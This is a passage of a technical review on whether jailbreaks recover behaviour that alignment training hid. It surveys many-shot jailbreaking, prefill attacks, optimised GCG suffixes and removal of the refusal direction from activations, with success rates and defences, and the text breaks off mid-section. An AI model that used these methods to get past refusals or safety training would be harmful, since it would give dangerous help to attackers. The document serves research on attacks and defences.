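Anil, Durmus and colleagues (2024) ran the main experiments in *Many-shot Jailbreaking*. They had a model without harmlessness training write hundreds of compliant answers to harmful requests, arranged these in random order as a dialogue, and sent it all as one message with the real request at the end. Most of the tests used Anthropic's Claude 2.0. Five examples never worked, but 256 consistently got the model to insult users and to produce violent or deceitful content. On the harmful requests, the success rate was still rising when the prompts reached nearly 70,000 tokens. On yes/no questions about malign personality traits, around 128 examples were enough to elicit the unwanted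 answers from Claude 2.0, GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Llama 2 70B and Mistral 7B.

These rates come from a classifier that detects refusals, so they measure the model's willingness to answer more than its skill. They also don't show whether the prompt restores a behaviour or teaches it. In the insult test, the model sees hundreds of harmless questions answered with abuse and then answers one more in the same way, which a model with no suppressed tendency to insult might also do.

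A test in which the examples and the final request covered different topics is more informative. Anil and colleagues asked Claude 2.0 for help with deception, using examples from every harmful category except deception. The attack worked as well as it did with matching examples, but it failed when all the examples were about discrimination. In the successful version, the prompt showed an assistant answering many kinds of harmful requests, but the model had to supply the content about deception on its own. This supports the claim that the knowledge survived alignment training. It is less clear whether the willingness to help also survived, because the prompt contained hundreds of examples of an assistant complying.

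Success rates are a blunt measure when an attack almost never works, so Anil and colleagues also tracked the probability that the model assigned to particular harmful answers. It followed a power law:

−E[log P(harmful answer | n examples)] = C · n^(−s) + F

C sets how improbable the answer is at the start, s sets how quickly examples make it more likely, and F is the floor below which its improbability cannot fall, however many examples are added. When F is zero, the law is a straight line on a graph with logarithmic axes, and researchers call C its intercept and s its slope.

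With made-up values of C = 10, s = 0.3 and no floor, one example gives the harmful answer a probability of 0.005%, 32 examples give 2.9% and 256 give 15%. Doubling C means the attacker needs ten times as many examples to reach the same probability. Cutting s to 0.03 instead has a far greater effect, with 256 examples giving only 0.02%. A defence that changes only the intercept (C) therefore only increases the number of examples needed, but one that flattens the slope (s) could stop the attack.

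Anil and colleagues found that supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning both raised the intercept, making harmful answers less probable at the start, but neither reduced the slope. They then trained models specifically against the attack, using prompts with up to ten harmful examples followed by a harmless answer. This raised the intercept again but hardly changed the slope on prompts with up to 30 examples. An attacker can also reduce the number of examples needed by combining them with a second jailbreak.

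This broadly agrees with the mixture theory. Training lowers the starting odds, and evidence from the prompt then counts as much as before. However, the measured curves are much more gradual than they would be if every example added the same β, which would take a model from almost certain refusal to almost certain compliance over a few dozen examples. *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (2025) accounts for this by keeping the log-odds as the prior plus the evidence, but having the evidence grow more slowly than the number of examples.

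The discount strongly affects how much protection a small α gives. If the evidence grew with the square root of the number of examples, the 28 sentences in the earlier calculation would become 764 and the 42 would become 1,718. Making the ill-behaved part a thousand times rarer would then force the attacker to supply more than 950 extra examples instead of 14.

The power law also weakens the case that this attack exploits something special about alignment. Anil and colleagues found the same kind of curve on six ordinary tests of reasoning and general knowledge. Within the Claude 2.0 family, larger models learned faster from examples, which made them more vulnerable. This suggests that harmful examples work through the same ability models use to learn any other pattern from a prompt. Similar curves can have different causes, though, and Anil and colleagues present theirs only as some evidence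 for a shared mechanism. If they are right, we can learn little from the attack about whether refusal is more fragile than other behaviour, because examples can change almost any behaviour.

One result fits the theory badly. With 205 examples in the prompt, the attack succeeded on 61% of requests about deception. Adding demonstrations of refusals lowered the success rate only to 54%, but a written warning placed before and after the prompt lowered it to 2%. If the warning were just more text typical of P₊, a short one should not outweigh 205 examples. Perhaps one explicit warning provides as much evidence as very many examples, or the model treats the warning as an instruction about how to read the rest. Anil and colleagues did not check how often the warning made the model refuse harmless requests.

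### Alignment as a changed prior

If alignment training only lowers the starting odds, then everything the base model knew about the suppressed behaviour should still be there. Arora, Jurafsky and colleagues (2024), in *Bayesian scaling laws for in-context learning*, tried to test this by fitting a formula in which the starting odds and the knowledge are separate terms. In the case of harmful examples, it gives the probability of the next harmful example after n of them as

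[ρ₁ · p₁^(Kn+1) + ρ₂ · p₂^(Kn+1)] / [ρ₁ · p₁^(Kn) + ρ₂ · p₂^(Kn)]

The prior ρ₁ is the model's probability, before any examples, that the task is to answer harmfully, and ρ₂ is the prior for the alternatives. An example has probability p₁ if the task is to answer harmfully and p₂ otherwise. The learning efficiency K sets how large an update each example causes, and long, informative examples cause larger updates.

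The log-odds that the task is to answer harmfully are then

ln(ρ₁/ρ₂) + K · n · ln(p₁/p₂)

which is the mixture theory again, with K · ln(p₁/p₂) in the place of β. The formula adds a ceiling. As the examples pile up, the probability approaches p₁ and goes no higher. Suppose p₁ is 0.8, p₂ is 0.2 and K is 1. If training lowers the prior from one in a thousand to one in a million, the attacker needs ten examples instead of five to bring the odds level, but the curve still climbs to 80%. If training lowers p₁ to 0.3, the curve stops at 30%, and no number of examples brings back the rest. Measuring the curve could therefore show whether training hid a behaviour or removed some of it.

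Arora and colleagues first tested this on artificial data whose makeup they knew. They trained small models, built like OpenAI's GPT-2, on strings of symbols from five sources. Each source was a hidden Markov model, a process that moves at random between unseen states and emits a symbol at each step. The training data contained equal amounts from all five, and the fitted priors were roughly equal, as they should be. Models with only one or two layers did not learn from examples in the prompt.

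The researchers then imitated alignment training by training the models further on one favoured source. A little of this training changed the priors strongly and left the models' knowledge of the other sources mostly intact. Larger models needed more training to shift the prior. With enough training, the models also gave lower probabilities to symbols from the disfavoured sources when the prompt was full of examples from those sources. So even in this simple setting, the claim that alignment just changes the prior holds only for light training.

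Even light preference optimisation did not fit the simple account. Arora and colleagues ran DPO with strings from the favoured source as the preferred answers and strings from the other sources as the rejected ones. This changed the per-example probabilities of all five sources and lowered even that of the favoured source. The DPO formula allows this because the gap between preferred and rejected answers can widen while both become less probable. The more DPO the models received, the worse every formula fitted their behaviour.

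Arora and colleagues also compared two real models, Llama 3.1 8B Base and its aligned version, Instruct. They gave both models prompts full of examples from several datasets, including harmful requests from HarmBench and three sets of personality questions. The fitted formula gave Instruct lower priors than Base for the unsafe behaviours. As the examples accumulated, however, both models came to assign a probability close to 1 to the unsafe behaviour being the task. Arora and colleagues conclude that instruction training lowered the prior but did not change the underlying knowledge, possibly because it used far less computation than pretraining.

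That conclusion depends on the formula being right, and the data do not rule out other formulas. The formula was compared with three other curves. The figures below are each curve's typical error divided by the average probability, so lower is better.

| Curve | Toy models, predicting from the first 5% of examples | Seven real aligned models, all examples |
|---|---|---|
| Bayesian formula | 0.049 | 0.163 |
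| Power law | 0.062 | 0.168 |
| Logistic curve | 0.081 | 0.160 |
| Power law with a bound | 0.114 | 0.164 |

The Bayesian formula predicted the toy models' behaviour best from a small amount of data. On real models, from 1 billion to 405 billion parameters, the four formulas performed similarly, and most of the differences were not statistically significant. The other three formulas contain no prior. If a fit shows that alignment lowered the prior, this means that the curve moved in a way the Bayesian formula can express as a lower prior, and a different formula would describe the same movement differently. Arora and colleagues acknowledge that they have not proved language models to be Bayesian learners.

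The comparison is also limited because it covers a single pair of models and Base got worse on long prompts. Instruct generally learned better from examples than Base did, except on the harmful requests. Either a lower prior or training that specifically slowed Instruct's learning of harmful behaviour could explain the exception.

I would put more weight on the experiments by Anil and colleagues, since they measured slopes during training without assuming a prior. Both lines of work suggest the same conclusion for the training methods they examined.

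### Training that flattens the slope

Alignment training may be able to do more than lower the prior. In *Mitigating Many-Shot Jailbreaking*, Ackerman and Panickssery (2025) trained Llama 3.1 8B Instruct on about 4,000 conversations. Some were attacks that contained 8 to 65 bad examples and ended in a proper refusal or a polite answer. The rest were ordinary conversations and a few harmless number puzzles that the model could solve only by learning from examples.

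Before this training, prompts with 48 examples of insults produced an inappropriate answer at least 96% of the time, compared with 3% or less afterwards. On one set of harmful requests, the rate fell from about 45% to 2%. The slope flattened on all four test sets and disappeared on three, including two that were not used in training. The model refused fewer harmless requests. It also still learned a harmless task from examples as well as before, which answers Anil and colleagues' worry that blocking the attack might damage in-context learning in general.

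Ackerman and Panickssery attribute their success to replacing the markers that separate the user's turns from the assistant's with made-up ones in half of the training attacks. Without these made-up markers, the training did not generalise. It may also matter that they tested on no more examples than the training had covered, whereas Anil and colleagues trained on up to ten examples and tested on up to 30. On the one test set where a slope remained, Ackerman and Panickssery project that the attack would start to work at about 256 examples, or 32,000 tokens. They tested only up to 8,192 tokens, but Llama 3.1 accepts 128,000, so an attacker could reach the projected length.

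Even with these limits, the result rules out the strongest version of the changed-prior account, in which alignment training can change only the starting odds. In the mixture theory's terms, the model learned to treat even many harmful examples in a user's message as weak evidence of how the assistant should answer. The evidence per example, β, fell close to zero for those prompts.

### Long prompts without harmful examples

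Later tests on newer models have found curves that do not fit a power law. *PANDAS* (2025) tested a strengthened version of the attack on five open models. With 64 examples, the attack succeeded on more than 60% of requests on Llama 3.1 8B, but adding examples did not always raise the success rate. The paper suggests that small models may make poor use of very long prompts, or that developers may have trained the models against the attack at particular lengths, since all five came out after the attack became public.

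Kim, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *What Really Matters in Many-Shot Attacks?*, tested prompts of up to 128,000 tokens on models from the Llama 3.1, Llama 3.2 and Qwen 2.5 families. They chose 50 requests that aligned models refused when asked directly. To separate the effect of the number of examples from that of prompt length, they built sets of 128, 512 and 2,048 examples with the same total length. The attacks' success rate depended mainly on length. It typically rose at 512 to 1,024 tokens, fell, and rose again near the maximum.

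The content of the examples mattered surprisingly little. Ordinary questions with harmless answers worked about as well as harmful examples, and they worked better on the Llama models. Meaningless filler text also worked better than harmful examples on the Llama 3.1 models. Under the mixture theory, harmless answers should not favour P₋ at all, so something else must have weakened the refusals.

Most of these prompts also opened with an instruction telling the model to misbehave. With a harmless instruction instead, the models largely resisted until the prompt was close to its maximum length. The filler may therefore have made a separate jailbreak more effective, so the results do not show that length alone undoes alignment. *When Refusals Fail* (2025) padded the prompts of AI agents, which carry out tasks over many steps, and found that refusal rates shifted unpredictably, with some models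 refusing more often after a certain amount of padding. The agents' general performance had dropped sharply by about 100,000 tokens, even in models that accept more than a million, so the apparent failure of safety training may partly be a general failure to handle long text.

Kim and colleagues also tested both the base and the aligned version of Llama 3.1 8B. Harmful examples worked better on the base model, as one would expect if alignment training had suppressed the behaviour. With harmless examples, the aligned model complied more often than the base model, which mostly did not comply on the same prompts, so the aligned model's compliance cannot be a return to the base model's behaviour. Kim and colleagues suspect that long runs of answered questions create a general tendency to answer whatever comes next. Alignment training could make a model more prone to this, since it rewards helpful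 answers far more often than refusals, but none of these experiments varied the helpfulness training to test this.

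## Answers whose first words are supplied by the user

Prefill lets an attacker write the start of the model's answer, instead of trying to influence it by filling the prompt with examples. For example, the attacker can place a few words of agreement after the special marker that opens the assistant's turn. Anyone can do this with a model whose weights have been published. Some companies, including Anthropic with Claude, have also offered prefill as a feature because it gives users more control over the output.

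Prefill is often very effective, and the leading explanation is that alignment training mainly changes the first few tokens of an answer.

### Where base and aligned models differ

In *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs*, Lin, Ravichander and colleagues (2023) compared base and aligned models token by token. They had an aligned model answer 1,000 varied requests, always picking its most probable token. At each position, they gave the base model the same request and the answer so far, and checked how highly it ranked the token the aligned model had picked. On average, the base model ranked that token first 77.7% of the time and in its top three 92.2% of the time.

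In an aligned model's answer about Chihuahuas, the words for the breed's name and most of the facts about its size were also the ones the base model ranked most likely. The models differed mostly on words that set the tone, such as "Thank" and "However", and on refusal words, such as "cannot" and "sorry". The differences shrank as the answer went on.

These percentages make the two models look more alike than they are. The base model was given an answer that the aligned model had started, and once an answer opens with an apology, almost any language model will continue it as a refusal. A single token can also reverse an answer. If the aligned model picks "cannot" where the base model would not, and the base model agrees with every later word, that counts as only one disagreement.

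Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, avoided the first problem by giving both models the same harmful answers. They used a jailbroken version of GPT-3.5 Turbo to answer 330 harmful requests from the HEx-PHI benchmark. They gave these answers to the base and aligned versions of Llama 2 7B and Gemma 7B, and measured the KL divergence between the two versions' predictions at each token. The divergence was high for the first few tokens and much lower after that. Once a harmful answer is under way, the aligned model predicts the next token much as the base model would. Qi and colleagues call this shallow safety alignment.

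Lin and colleagues also found that the divergence fell later in the answer on their varied requests, so the pattern is not specific to safety. Alignment training seems to change the start of an answer most, whatever the topic.

Qi and colleagues also ran the experiment in reverse, giving base models the opening of a refusal. The aligned Llama began 96.1% of its answers to the harmful requests with "I cannot" or "I apologize". The table shows how often the base models gave harmful answers when they had to start with similar words.

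| Opening supplied | Base Llama 2 7B | Base Gemma 7B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 68.6% | 85.4% |
| "I apologize" | 14.4% | 14.1% |
| "I am unable" | 8.1% | 3.9% |
| "I apologize, but I cannot" | 2.1% | 1.0% |

When their answers were started with the first five words of a refusal, the base models looked almost as safe as the aligned ones, because they had already learned from ordinary text how a refusal continues. An aligned model could therefore score well on safety tests even if its training had only made these openings more likely.

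### How much a supplied opening recovers

A model's probability of giving a particular harmful answer is a product:

P(answer | request) = P(opening | request) · P(rest | request, opening)

Training can make a harmful answer very rare by reducing only the probability that the model starts it. Suppose a base model starts a harmful answer with probability 0.6 and, once started, completes it with probability 0.5, so it gives the whole answer 30% of the time. If training cuts the first probability to 0.0006 and leaves the second unchanged, the whole answer becomes a thousand times rarer, but an attacker who supplies the opening still gets the rest half the time.

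Qi and colleagues gave the aligned Llama 2 7B the first tokens of harmful answers, let it continue, and used GPT-4 to judge the results. Supplying five tokens raised the attack success rate from near zero to 42.1%. The rate was 56.1% with 20 tokens and 57.0% with 40.

The right baseline for the 57.0% is the base model with the same prefill. The base model scored 68.6% without a prefill, so comparing the two figures does not show that prefill restored most of the original behaviour. In the invented example, supplying the opening raises the base model's rate of harmful answers from 30% to 50%.

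The supplied tokens also came from real harmful answers, so a 40-token opening may have included some of the harmful content. A harmful answer is better evidence that the behaviour survived alignment training if the opening only agrees to help, because the model then has to provide all the harmful content itself.

### Why training might stop early

Qi and colleagues argue that models fail to recover from harmful openings because their training data contains few examples of doing so. People who write answers for supervised fine-tuning would not naturally begin one with bomb instructions and then refuse. Reinforcement learning uses the model's own answers, and once the model has learned to open with a refusal, it almost never produces a harmful opening, so it is rarely trained to recover from one.

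They tested this by creating 256 examples of the missing data, in which a harmful answer breaks off after up to 100 tokens and turns into a refusal. They retrained the aligned Llama on these, along with ordinary requests to preserve its other behaviour. The success rate of prefills from five to 40 tokens fell to between 2.8% and 4.5%. Retraining also lowered Llama's win rate against an older OpenAI model on general answer quality from 51.8% to 49.5%.

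Bach, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Deep Alignment Through The Lens Of Incomplete Learning*, trace the problem to the training procedure. Training adjusts the weights by following a gradient, which shows how each weight should change to improve the model's predictions. Bach and colleagues argue that early tokens affect this gradient more than late ones, because more predictions depend on them. Safety training would then have little effect on the later parts of an answer.

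They derive this from the form of the training objective. Qi and colleagues did measure gradients, while retraining an aligned model on 100 harmful answers, and found them largest at the first few tokens. But the aligned model also gave those tokens the lowest probabilities, and improbable tokens tend to produce large gradients at any position. The success of the 256 recovery examples also counts against the idea that gradients are too weak later on. Once the data included those examples, ordinary training changed the model's behaviour 40 tokens into an answer, which suggests that the main thing missing had been suitable data.

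To look for gaps in the alignment training, Bach and colleagues also listed the tokens to which the base model gave a higher probability than the aligned model did. They found more of these tokens on harmful requests than on harmless ones, but most were punctuation, formatting and common words. Some such tokens must exist whenever two models' probabilities differ, because each model's probabilities add up to one. The researchers also compared the base Llama 3.1 with the aligned Llama 3, so some of the differences may be unrelated to alignment.

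Lowering the probability of these tokens during generation cut the success rate of a four-token prefill on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct from 47.5% to 0.2%. But the method pushes the model away from the base model in every respect, which also makes it more likely to refuse, so the result doesn't mean that punctuation makes models vulnerable.

### The harm signal during a prefill

A model might comply after a prefill because it no longer detects that the request is harmful, or because it detects the harm and continues anyway. *Breaking Refusal in the First Half* (Kwon, 2026) tested these two explanations on Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small open model. The model refused all 100 harmful requests without a prefill, but only 3 when its answer began with a short phrase of agreement.

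A probe that reads the last token of the request gave an average harm score of 0.975 to the harmful requests the model went on to answer, compared with 0.055 for harmless requests. The prefill could not have changed these scores, because the model processes text from left to right and the supplied words come after the request. The scores rule out the idea that the model complied because it failed to recognise the requests as harmful.

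With a weaker opening, the model refused 41 of 70 harmful requests and complied with the other 29. The harm score predicted which requests it would refuse somewhat better than chance. Recognising harm apparently still makes the model more likely to refuse, but a strong opening overrides this effect.

Kwon then tried to restore the refusals by adding the harm signal, the direction that separates harmful from harmless requests, to the activations of the answer. Adding it to the first half of the answer restored refusal on 42% of requests, about as many as adding it throughout. Adding it to the second half restored it on only 6%, even at double strength. In similar runs, a random direction of the same size restored refusal on about 14%, so some of the 42% comes from disturbing the model at all.

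Kwon's window covered the supplied words and the next 18 tokens, so its "first half" ended only about seven tokens into the model's own text. When Kwon added the signal to those tokens but not to the supplied words, it restored at most 3%, so the signal has to reach the supplied words themselves.

A fuller intervention worked better. Kwon took the average difference between the model's activations when it was refusing and when it was complying, and added it to the activations in the early part of the answer. Refusal returned on 74% of new requests, compared with none for a random change of the same size. The model could evidently still refuse after a prefill if its activations were shifted towards refusal.

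To test whether the prefill was defeating a safety mechanism, Kwon blocked the early tokens of the answer from attending to the prefill. As a control, Kwon blocked the same amount of attention to other parts of the prompt. The experiment included base models and one aligned model. The figures are the share of answers that an automated rule classified as containing harmful content.

| Model | Nothing blocked | Opening blocked | Other text blocked |
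|---|---|---|---|
| Aligned Qwen2.5-1.5B | 51% | 18% | 50% |
| Base Qwen2.5-1.5B | 64% | 25% | 64% |
| Base Qwen2.5-7B | 68% | 30% | 66% |

The base models' answers depended just as much on the opening, although these models had no safety training. Most of the prefill's effect therefore comes from ordinary text continuation. An opening that agreed to write a poem produced no harmful instructions and almost no refusals, as expected if the model was simply continuing the text it was given.

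Alignment training did have an effect. When Kwon blocked the opening, the aligned model moved about eight times as much of the freed probability to refusal words as the base model did.

The table also reports results for the base models, a baseline that the Llama experiments lacked. With the same kind of opening, the aligned 1.5B model produced harmful content in 51% of answers and its base model in 64%, so the prefill restored most of the behaviour. The aligned 7B model produced harmful content in only 16% of answers, against 68% for its base model. Either alignment training had changed more than the opening of the 7B model's answers, or the short phrase of agreement was too weak to overcome that training. The automated rule misses some harmful text, so all these figures are probably too low.

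This work has a single author, Kwon, and its detailed experiments used only two aligned models, of 1.5 and 3.8 billion parameters. Kwon also tested the basic attack on larger models. Refusals fell from 98% to 24% on the aligned Qwen2.5-7B and from 100% to 15% on a 14-billion-parameter model from Microsoft. But blocking the opening did not clearly restore refusals on that 7B model.

### Prefill on the largest open models

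The attack itself works at far larger scales. *Exposing the Systematic Vulnerability of Open-Weight Models to Prefill Attacks* (Struppek, Gleave and Pelrine, 2026), a study for the safety research organisation FAR.AI, tested 50 models from six developers. It used 179 plainly harmful requests, mostly about weapons of mass destruction, and 23 kinds of opening, each in five versions. An attack counted as successful only when two judge models both rated the answer seriously harmful.

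That gives the attacker 115 attempts per request, so Struppek and colleagues also asked each question 115 times without a prefill. DeepSeek-R1 gave a harmful answer to 83% of the requests at least once even then, so a prefill could raise that figure only a little. Other models, such as Kimi K2 Thinking, seldom gave harmful answers in these attempts.

In tests on six large recent models, the best single kind of opening succeeded on 74% of requests for GLM-4.7 and on more than 90% for most of the others. When all 23 kinds could be tried, success approached 100% on nearly all of the models. The main exception, at 75%, was Qwen3-Next Thinking, a reasoning model that writes out its thoughts before it answers. Some reasoning models resisted general-purpose openings but not ones written specially for them. Within a family, larger models were generally no safer than smaller ones.

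The newest models refuse direct requests more reliably, which makes the contrast starker. In *Security Stress Test* (May 2026), Struppek, McIntyre and Pelrine reported that DeepSeek-V4-Pro refused all their direct harmful requests, but that prefill succeeded 99.6% of the time. The jailbroken model also kept nearly all of its ability in biology, chemistry and coding. However, two jailbreaks that supplied no part of the answer succeeded just as often and took less time to prepare, so removing the model's weakness to prefill would not have made it safe.

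In November, FAR.AI reported on Kimi K3.1 Pro, a model from the Beijing company Moonshot. According to Reuters' *Moonshot Curbs Hacking Ability In New Kimi Model* (2026), the company describes it as a "3-trillion-parameter-class" model, which would make it about 2,000 times the size of Kwon's main test model. Struppek, Ceballo and Pelrine (2026), in *A few lines of text bypass Kimi K3.1 Pro's safeguards*, found that it complied with 0.3% of direct harmful requests. When they began every answer with the same short piece of text, it gave harmful help on up to 99.4% of requests.

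A fixed text cannot contain the answers to many different questions, so the harmful content must have come from the model. This is strong evidence that the ability survives alignment training in one of the largest open models. It is weaker evidence of how the attack works, because nobody has repeated Kwon's internal experiments on a model that large.

### Training and engineering against it

If shallow alignment is the cause, deeper alignment should fix the problem. The recovery examples almost eliminated the attack on Llama 2, but results on newer models are mixed. Bach and colleagues trained four models to suppress the tokens that the base model preferred, and measured the success of long prefills before and after:

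| Model | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B Chat | 23.0% | 0.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 90.1% | 14.8% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B Instruct | 85.9% | 44.3% |
| Qwen 3 8B | 96.1% | 16.4% |

Llama 2, the oldest of the four models, was initially by far the most resistant. But prefilling had succeeded on it up to 57.0% of the time in tests by Qi and colleagues, which used different openings and requests, so these rates depend on the particular prefills as much as on the model.

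Training aimed at other attacks also helps some models resist prefill. *Fail-Closed Alignment for Large Language Models* (2026) describes a method aimed at jailbreaks in the user's message. Across five models, it cut the average success rate of prefill attacks from 49.6% to 21.7%, but they still succeeded at least 83.5% of the time on Llama 3 8B.

The opening of an answer can also be used for defence. In *ShallowDefend*, Ma, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained models to begin each answer by assessing the user's intent and writing a decision to comply or refuse. Even before this training, forcing the written decision to be a refusal produced a safe reply every time, much as a few words of apology had done for the base models. Training raised Llama 3.1 8B's average score for safe replies in multi-turn attacks from 59.9% to 90.4%, but it also raised the model's refusal rate from 10.0% to 20.4%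 on a test of harmless requests that sound dangerous. The method offers no obvious protection against prefill, because an attacker who can write the start of the answer can write the decision too.

Zhang, Estornell and colleagues (2025) ran the hardest test of deeper alignment in *Any-Depth Alignment*. They retrained a GPT model to write long harmful answers and used up to 2,500 tokens of these as prefills. Models trained with recovery examples, which covered at most 100 harmful tokens, refused only about 40% of the time after 500. Claude Sonnet 4, a commercial model, refused less than 25% of the time after 100. These figures come from a search for refusal phrases in the next 50 tokens, so a model that changed the subject without refusing would count as a failure.

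The added protection was also easy to lose. When Zhang and colleagues retrained a recovery-trained Gemma 2 9B on harmless instructions, its refusal rate at 100 tokens fell from 90% to 10% after 50 steps.

Zhang and colleagues propose a defence that does not change the model's weights. Alignment training teaches models to refuse immediately after the marker that opens the assistant's turn, so they insert that marker again in the middle of the answer. At regular intervals, the system copies the unfinished answer, adds the marker to the copy and lets the model write up to 20 more tokens. If these contain a refusal, the system stops the answer. Otherwise it discards the copy and continues the original answer.

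With this method, Claude Sonnet 4 refused more than 95% of the time, even after 500 harmful tokens. At that length, the method raised Gemma 2 9B's refusal rate on four sets of harmful requests from at most 1.3% to between 79.2% and 93.6%. These results support the idea of shallow alignment, because the models refused again as soon as they were back at the kind of position where they had learned to refuse.

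A second version uses a probe to read the activations at the inserted marker and stops the answer if they indicate harm, without waiting for the model to refuse. The probe caught nearly 100% of harmful answers at every length tested, and still caught over 99% at 100 tokens after 1,000 steps of harmless retraining. It rarely stopped harmless answers. The same kind of probe was much less accurate on the last token of the answer.

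Deeper training did not help against every other jailbreak. AutoDAN, an automated attack that rewrites the user's message, succeeded on 92% of requests to the ordinary Gemma 2 9B and 94% of requests to the recovery-trained version. Shallow alignment therefore explains prefill attacks well but AutoDAN poorly. The probe stopped AutoDAN almost completely because it checks the answer for harm, regardless of how the attacker obtained it.

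Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that anyone who runs an open-weight model can switch these checks off. The method suits companies that run models on their own servers, and those companies can also stop users from writing the start of the answer.

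## Optimised suffixes and the refusal direction

Most users of commercial chatbots cannot write the start of the model's answer, but they can look for a prompt that leads the model to begin by agreeing. In 2023, Zou and colleagues published an automated way to search for such prompts, Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG). It produces a suffix, a string of tokens that the attacker adds to the end of a harmful request. The suffix usually looks like gibberish.

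The search looks for the suffix s that maximises

Σ log P(oᵢ | xᵢ, s)

where xᵢ is a harmful request, oᵢ is an opening that agrees to answer it, and the sum runs over a set of requests. Finding a suffix takes gradients, but anyone can then send it as ordinary text. The objective covers only the opening, so a suffix that works supports the survival claim in the same way as a prefill that merely agrees to help.

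### Transfer to other models

Zou and colleagues optimised suffixes on two families of open chat models, Vicuna and Guanaco, and reported that the same suffixes also worked on other models, including GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Such transfer would let attackers develop suffixes on an open model and use them against a commercial one. It would also suggest that alignment training leaves a similar weakness in every model.

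Meade, Patel and Reddy (2025), in *Investigating Adversarial Trigger Transfer in Large Language Models*, found far less transfer across 13 open models. Because some of the models gave harmful answers even without a suffix, they added each suffix to 25 harmful requests and measured how much the share of harmful answers rose. Six models had been trained with preference optimisation: two versions each of Llama 2 Chat, Gemma and Starling. On these six, the average rise from suffixes optimised on the original source models was close to zero. Suffixes optimised on Llama 2 7B Chat did not work reliably even on Llama 2 13B Chat.

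When Meade and colleagues repeated part of the original experiment, they got similar success rates on the four models both studies tested. They also reproduced the transfer to GPT-3.5, but saw little transfer to GPT-4. They attributed their different conclusion to testing a wider range of models.

Attacking a preference-optimised model directly was often hard too. Three searches on Llama 2 13B Chat, each lasting up to 24 hours, found suffixes that raised the share of harmful answers by an average of 4 percentage points. Two of the three suffixes produced no harmful answers.

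Models trained only to imitate good answers were much more vulnerable to optimised suffixes than preference-optimised models were. Meade and colleagues retrained the base Llama 2 7B on conversations in which Llama 2 7B Chat had written the answers. The resulting model refused harmful requests almost as reliably as the preference-optimised models. But after 100 steps of the search, suffixes had raised its share of harmful answers by at least 40 percentage points, while Llama 2 7B Chat's share had not risen. Suffixes found on imitation-trained models also worked on requests not used in the search, including requests for hate speech.

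Two models that refuse about equally often can therefore differ enormously in how easily a suffix breaks them. The one controlled comparison is evidence against preference optimisation as the explanation. Meade and colleagues trained a model with 1.3 billion parameters twice on the same data, once with supervised fine-tuning and once with DPO, a preference optimisation method, and the search broke both versions equally fast. They suspect that the model or the dataset was too small for DPO to work well. Several of the robust models had also gone through extensive red-teaming, in which people attack a model so that its developer can fix the weaknesses they find. That may matter more than the training algorithm.

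A suffix that has to work on 25 different requests is also harder to find than one that has to work on a single request. Coalson and Hong, in *Fail-Closed Alignment for Large Language Models*, used a standard version of the attack that searches for a separate suffix for each request. It succeeded on 58.0% of requests to the chat version of Llama 2 7B and 17.5% of requests to Llama 3 8B. The two studies used different judges, so their figures are not strictly comparable, but preference optimisation does not block suffixes in general.

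### One direction for refusal

Success rates do not reveal what a suffix changes inside the model. The best-known account comes from *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*. Arditi and colleagues gave chat models harmful and harmless requests and recorded the activations at the tokens just after each request, before the answer begins. They averaged the activations for each group and subtracted one average from the other:

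r = mean(harmful) − mean(harmless)

This gives one candidate direction for each layer and token position. They kept the candidate with the strongest effect on refusal, which they tested in two ways. To add the direction, they replaced an activation x with x + r. To remove it, they replaced x, at every layer and every token, with

x − (x · r / |r|²) r

Here x · r is the dot product, the sum of the products of matching entries, and |r| is the length of r.

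Suppose that activations had only two numbers instead of thousands. If harmful requests average (5, 6) and harmless ones average (2, 2), then the difference r is (3, 4) and |r|² is 25. A harmful request at (4, 7) has a dot product of 40 with r. Removing the direction subtracts 40/25 of r, which is (4.8, 6.4), and leaves (−0.8, 0.6). A harmless request at (2, 1) has a dot product of 10 with r, so removing the direction subtracts (1.2, 1.6) and leaves (0.8, −0.6). Both results have a dot product of zero with r, so later layers can no longer use this direction to tell the requests apart. The two points still differ, so other directions may still carry information about harm. Adding r to the harmless request instead gives (5, 5), whose dot product with r is 35, close to the harmful request's 40.

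Arditi and colleagues found a working refusal direction in all 13 chat models they tried, which had up to 72 billion parameters. Removing the direction made the models answer harmful requests, and adding it made them refuse harmless ones. Coalson and Hong later repeated the removal on four models, using 200 harmful requests. The rate of harmful answers rose from 2.5% to 92.0% on Llama 3 8B and from 1.0% to 66.5% on Llama 2 7B.

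These experiments show that refusal in ordinary chat models depends on the refusal direction. They are weaker evidence that alignment training created this dependence, because removing the direction also nearly eliminated refusals in base Qwen and Gemma models. Removing it can therefore eliminate refusals that come from pretraining, as well as restore behaviour that alignment training suppressed.

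A single direction can also control behaviours other than refusal. *HARC* (Chua, Wu and colleagues, 2026) lists truthfulness, sentiment and instruction-following among the concepts for which researchers have extracted directions with the same method. To show that refusal is unusually fragile, researchers would have to find that removing its direction does more damage than removing the directions for these other concepts.

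### What attacks do to the direction

Removing a direction requires access to the activations, so the result applies to inputs only if text can have the same effect. Arditi and colleagues found that a suffix suppressed the refusal direction, but they studied only one suffix on one model. Coalson and Hong tested six kinds of jailbreak, including suffixes, persuasion and role-play prompts collected from the web. All six reduced activation along the direction in most cases, by up to 83%.

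That correlation could arise even if weakening the direction doesn't cause the model to comply. If activation along the direction partly reflects whether the model is going to refuse, it will be weak whenever the model is going to comply, whatever the reason. Coalson and Hong tested for a causal effect by intervening on a version of Gemma 2 9B trained on recovery examples. An attack that reverses the order of the words in a request succeeded on 82.0% of requests to this model and cut activation along the direction by 96.4%. When they restored the direction during the answer, the attack's success rate fell to 0.0%. When they added a random vector of the same size instead, the rate was 80.0%.

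This is the clearest evidence here that a text attack can work through the refusal direction, but it covers only one attack on one model. Adding the direction can also make a model refuse harmless requests, so a test with harmless reversed requests would show whether the restored signal still distinguishes harmful from harmless requests or simply forces a refusal.

A suffix may leave much of the refusal process unchanged. In *Tracing the Dynamics of Refusal*, Hu, Wang and colleagues (2026) looked for where in a model the decision to refuse forms. They used pairs of questions that differ only in a key word, such as how to make a bomb and how to make a cake. They copied the activations at one token, over three neighbouring layers, from the harmful question into the harmless one and checked whether the model then refused to explain how to make a cake.

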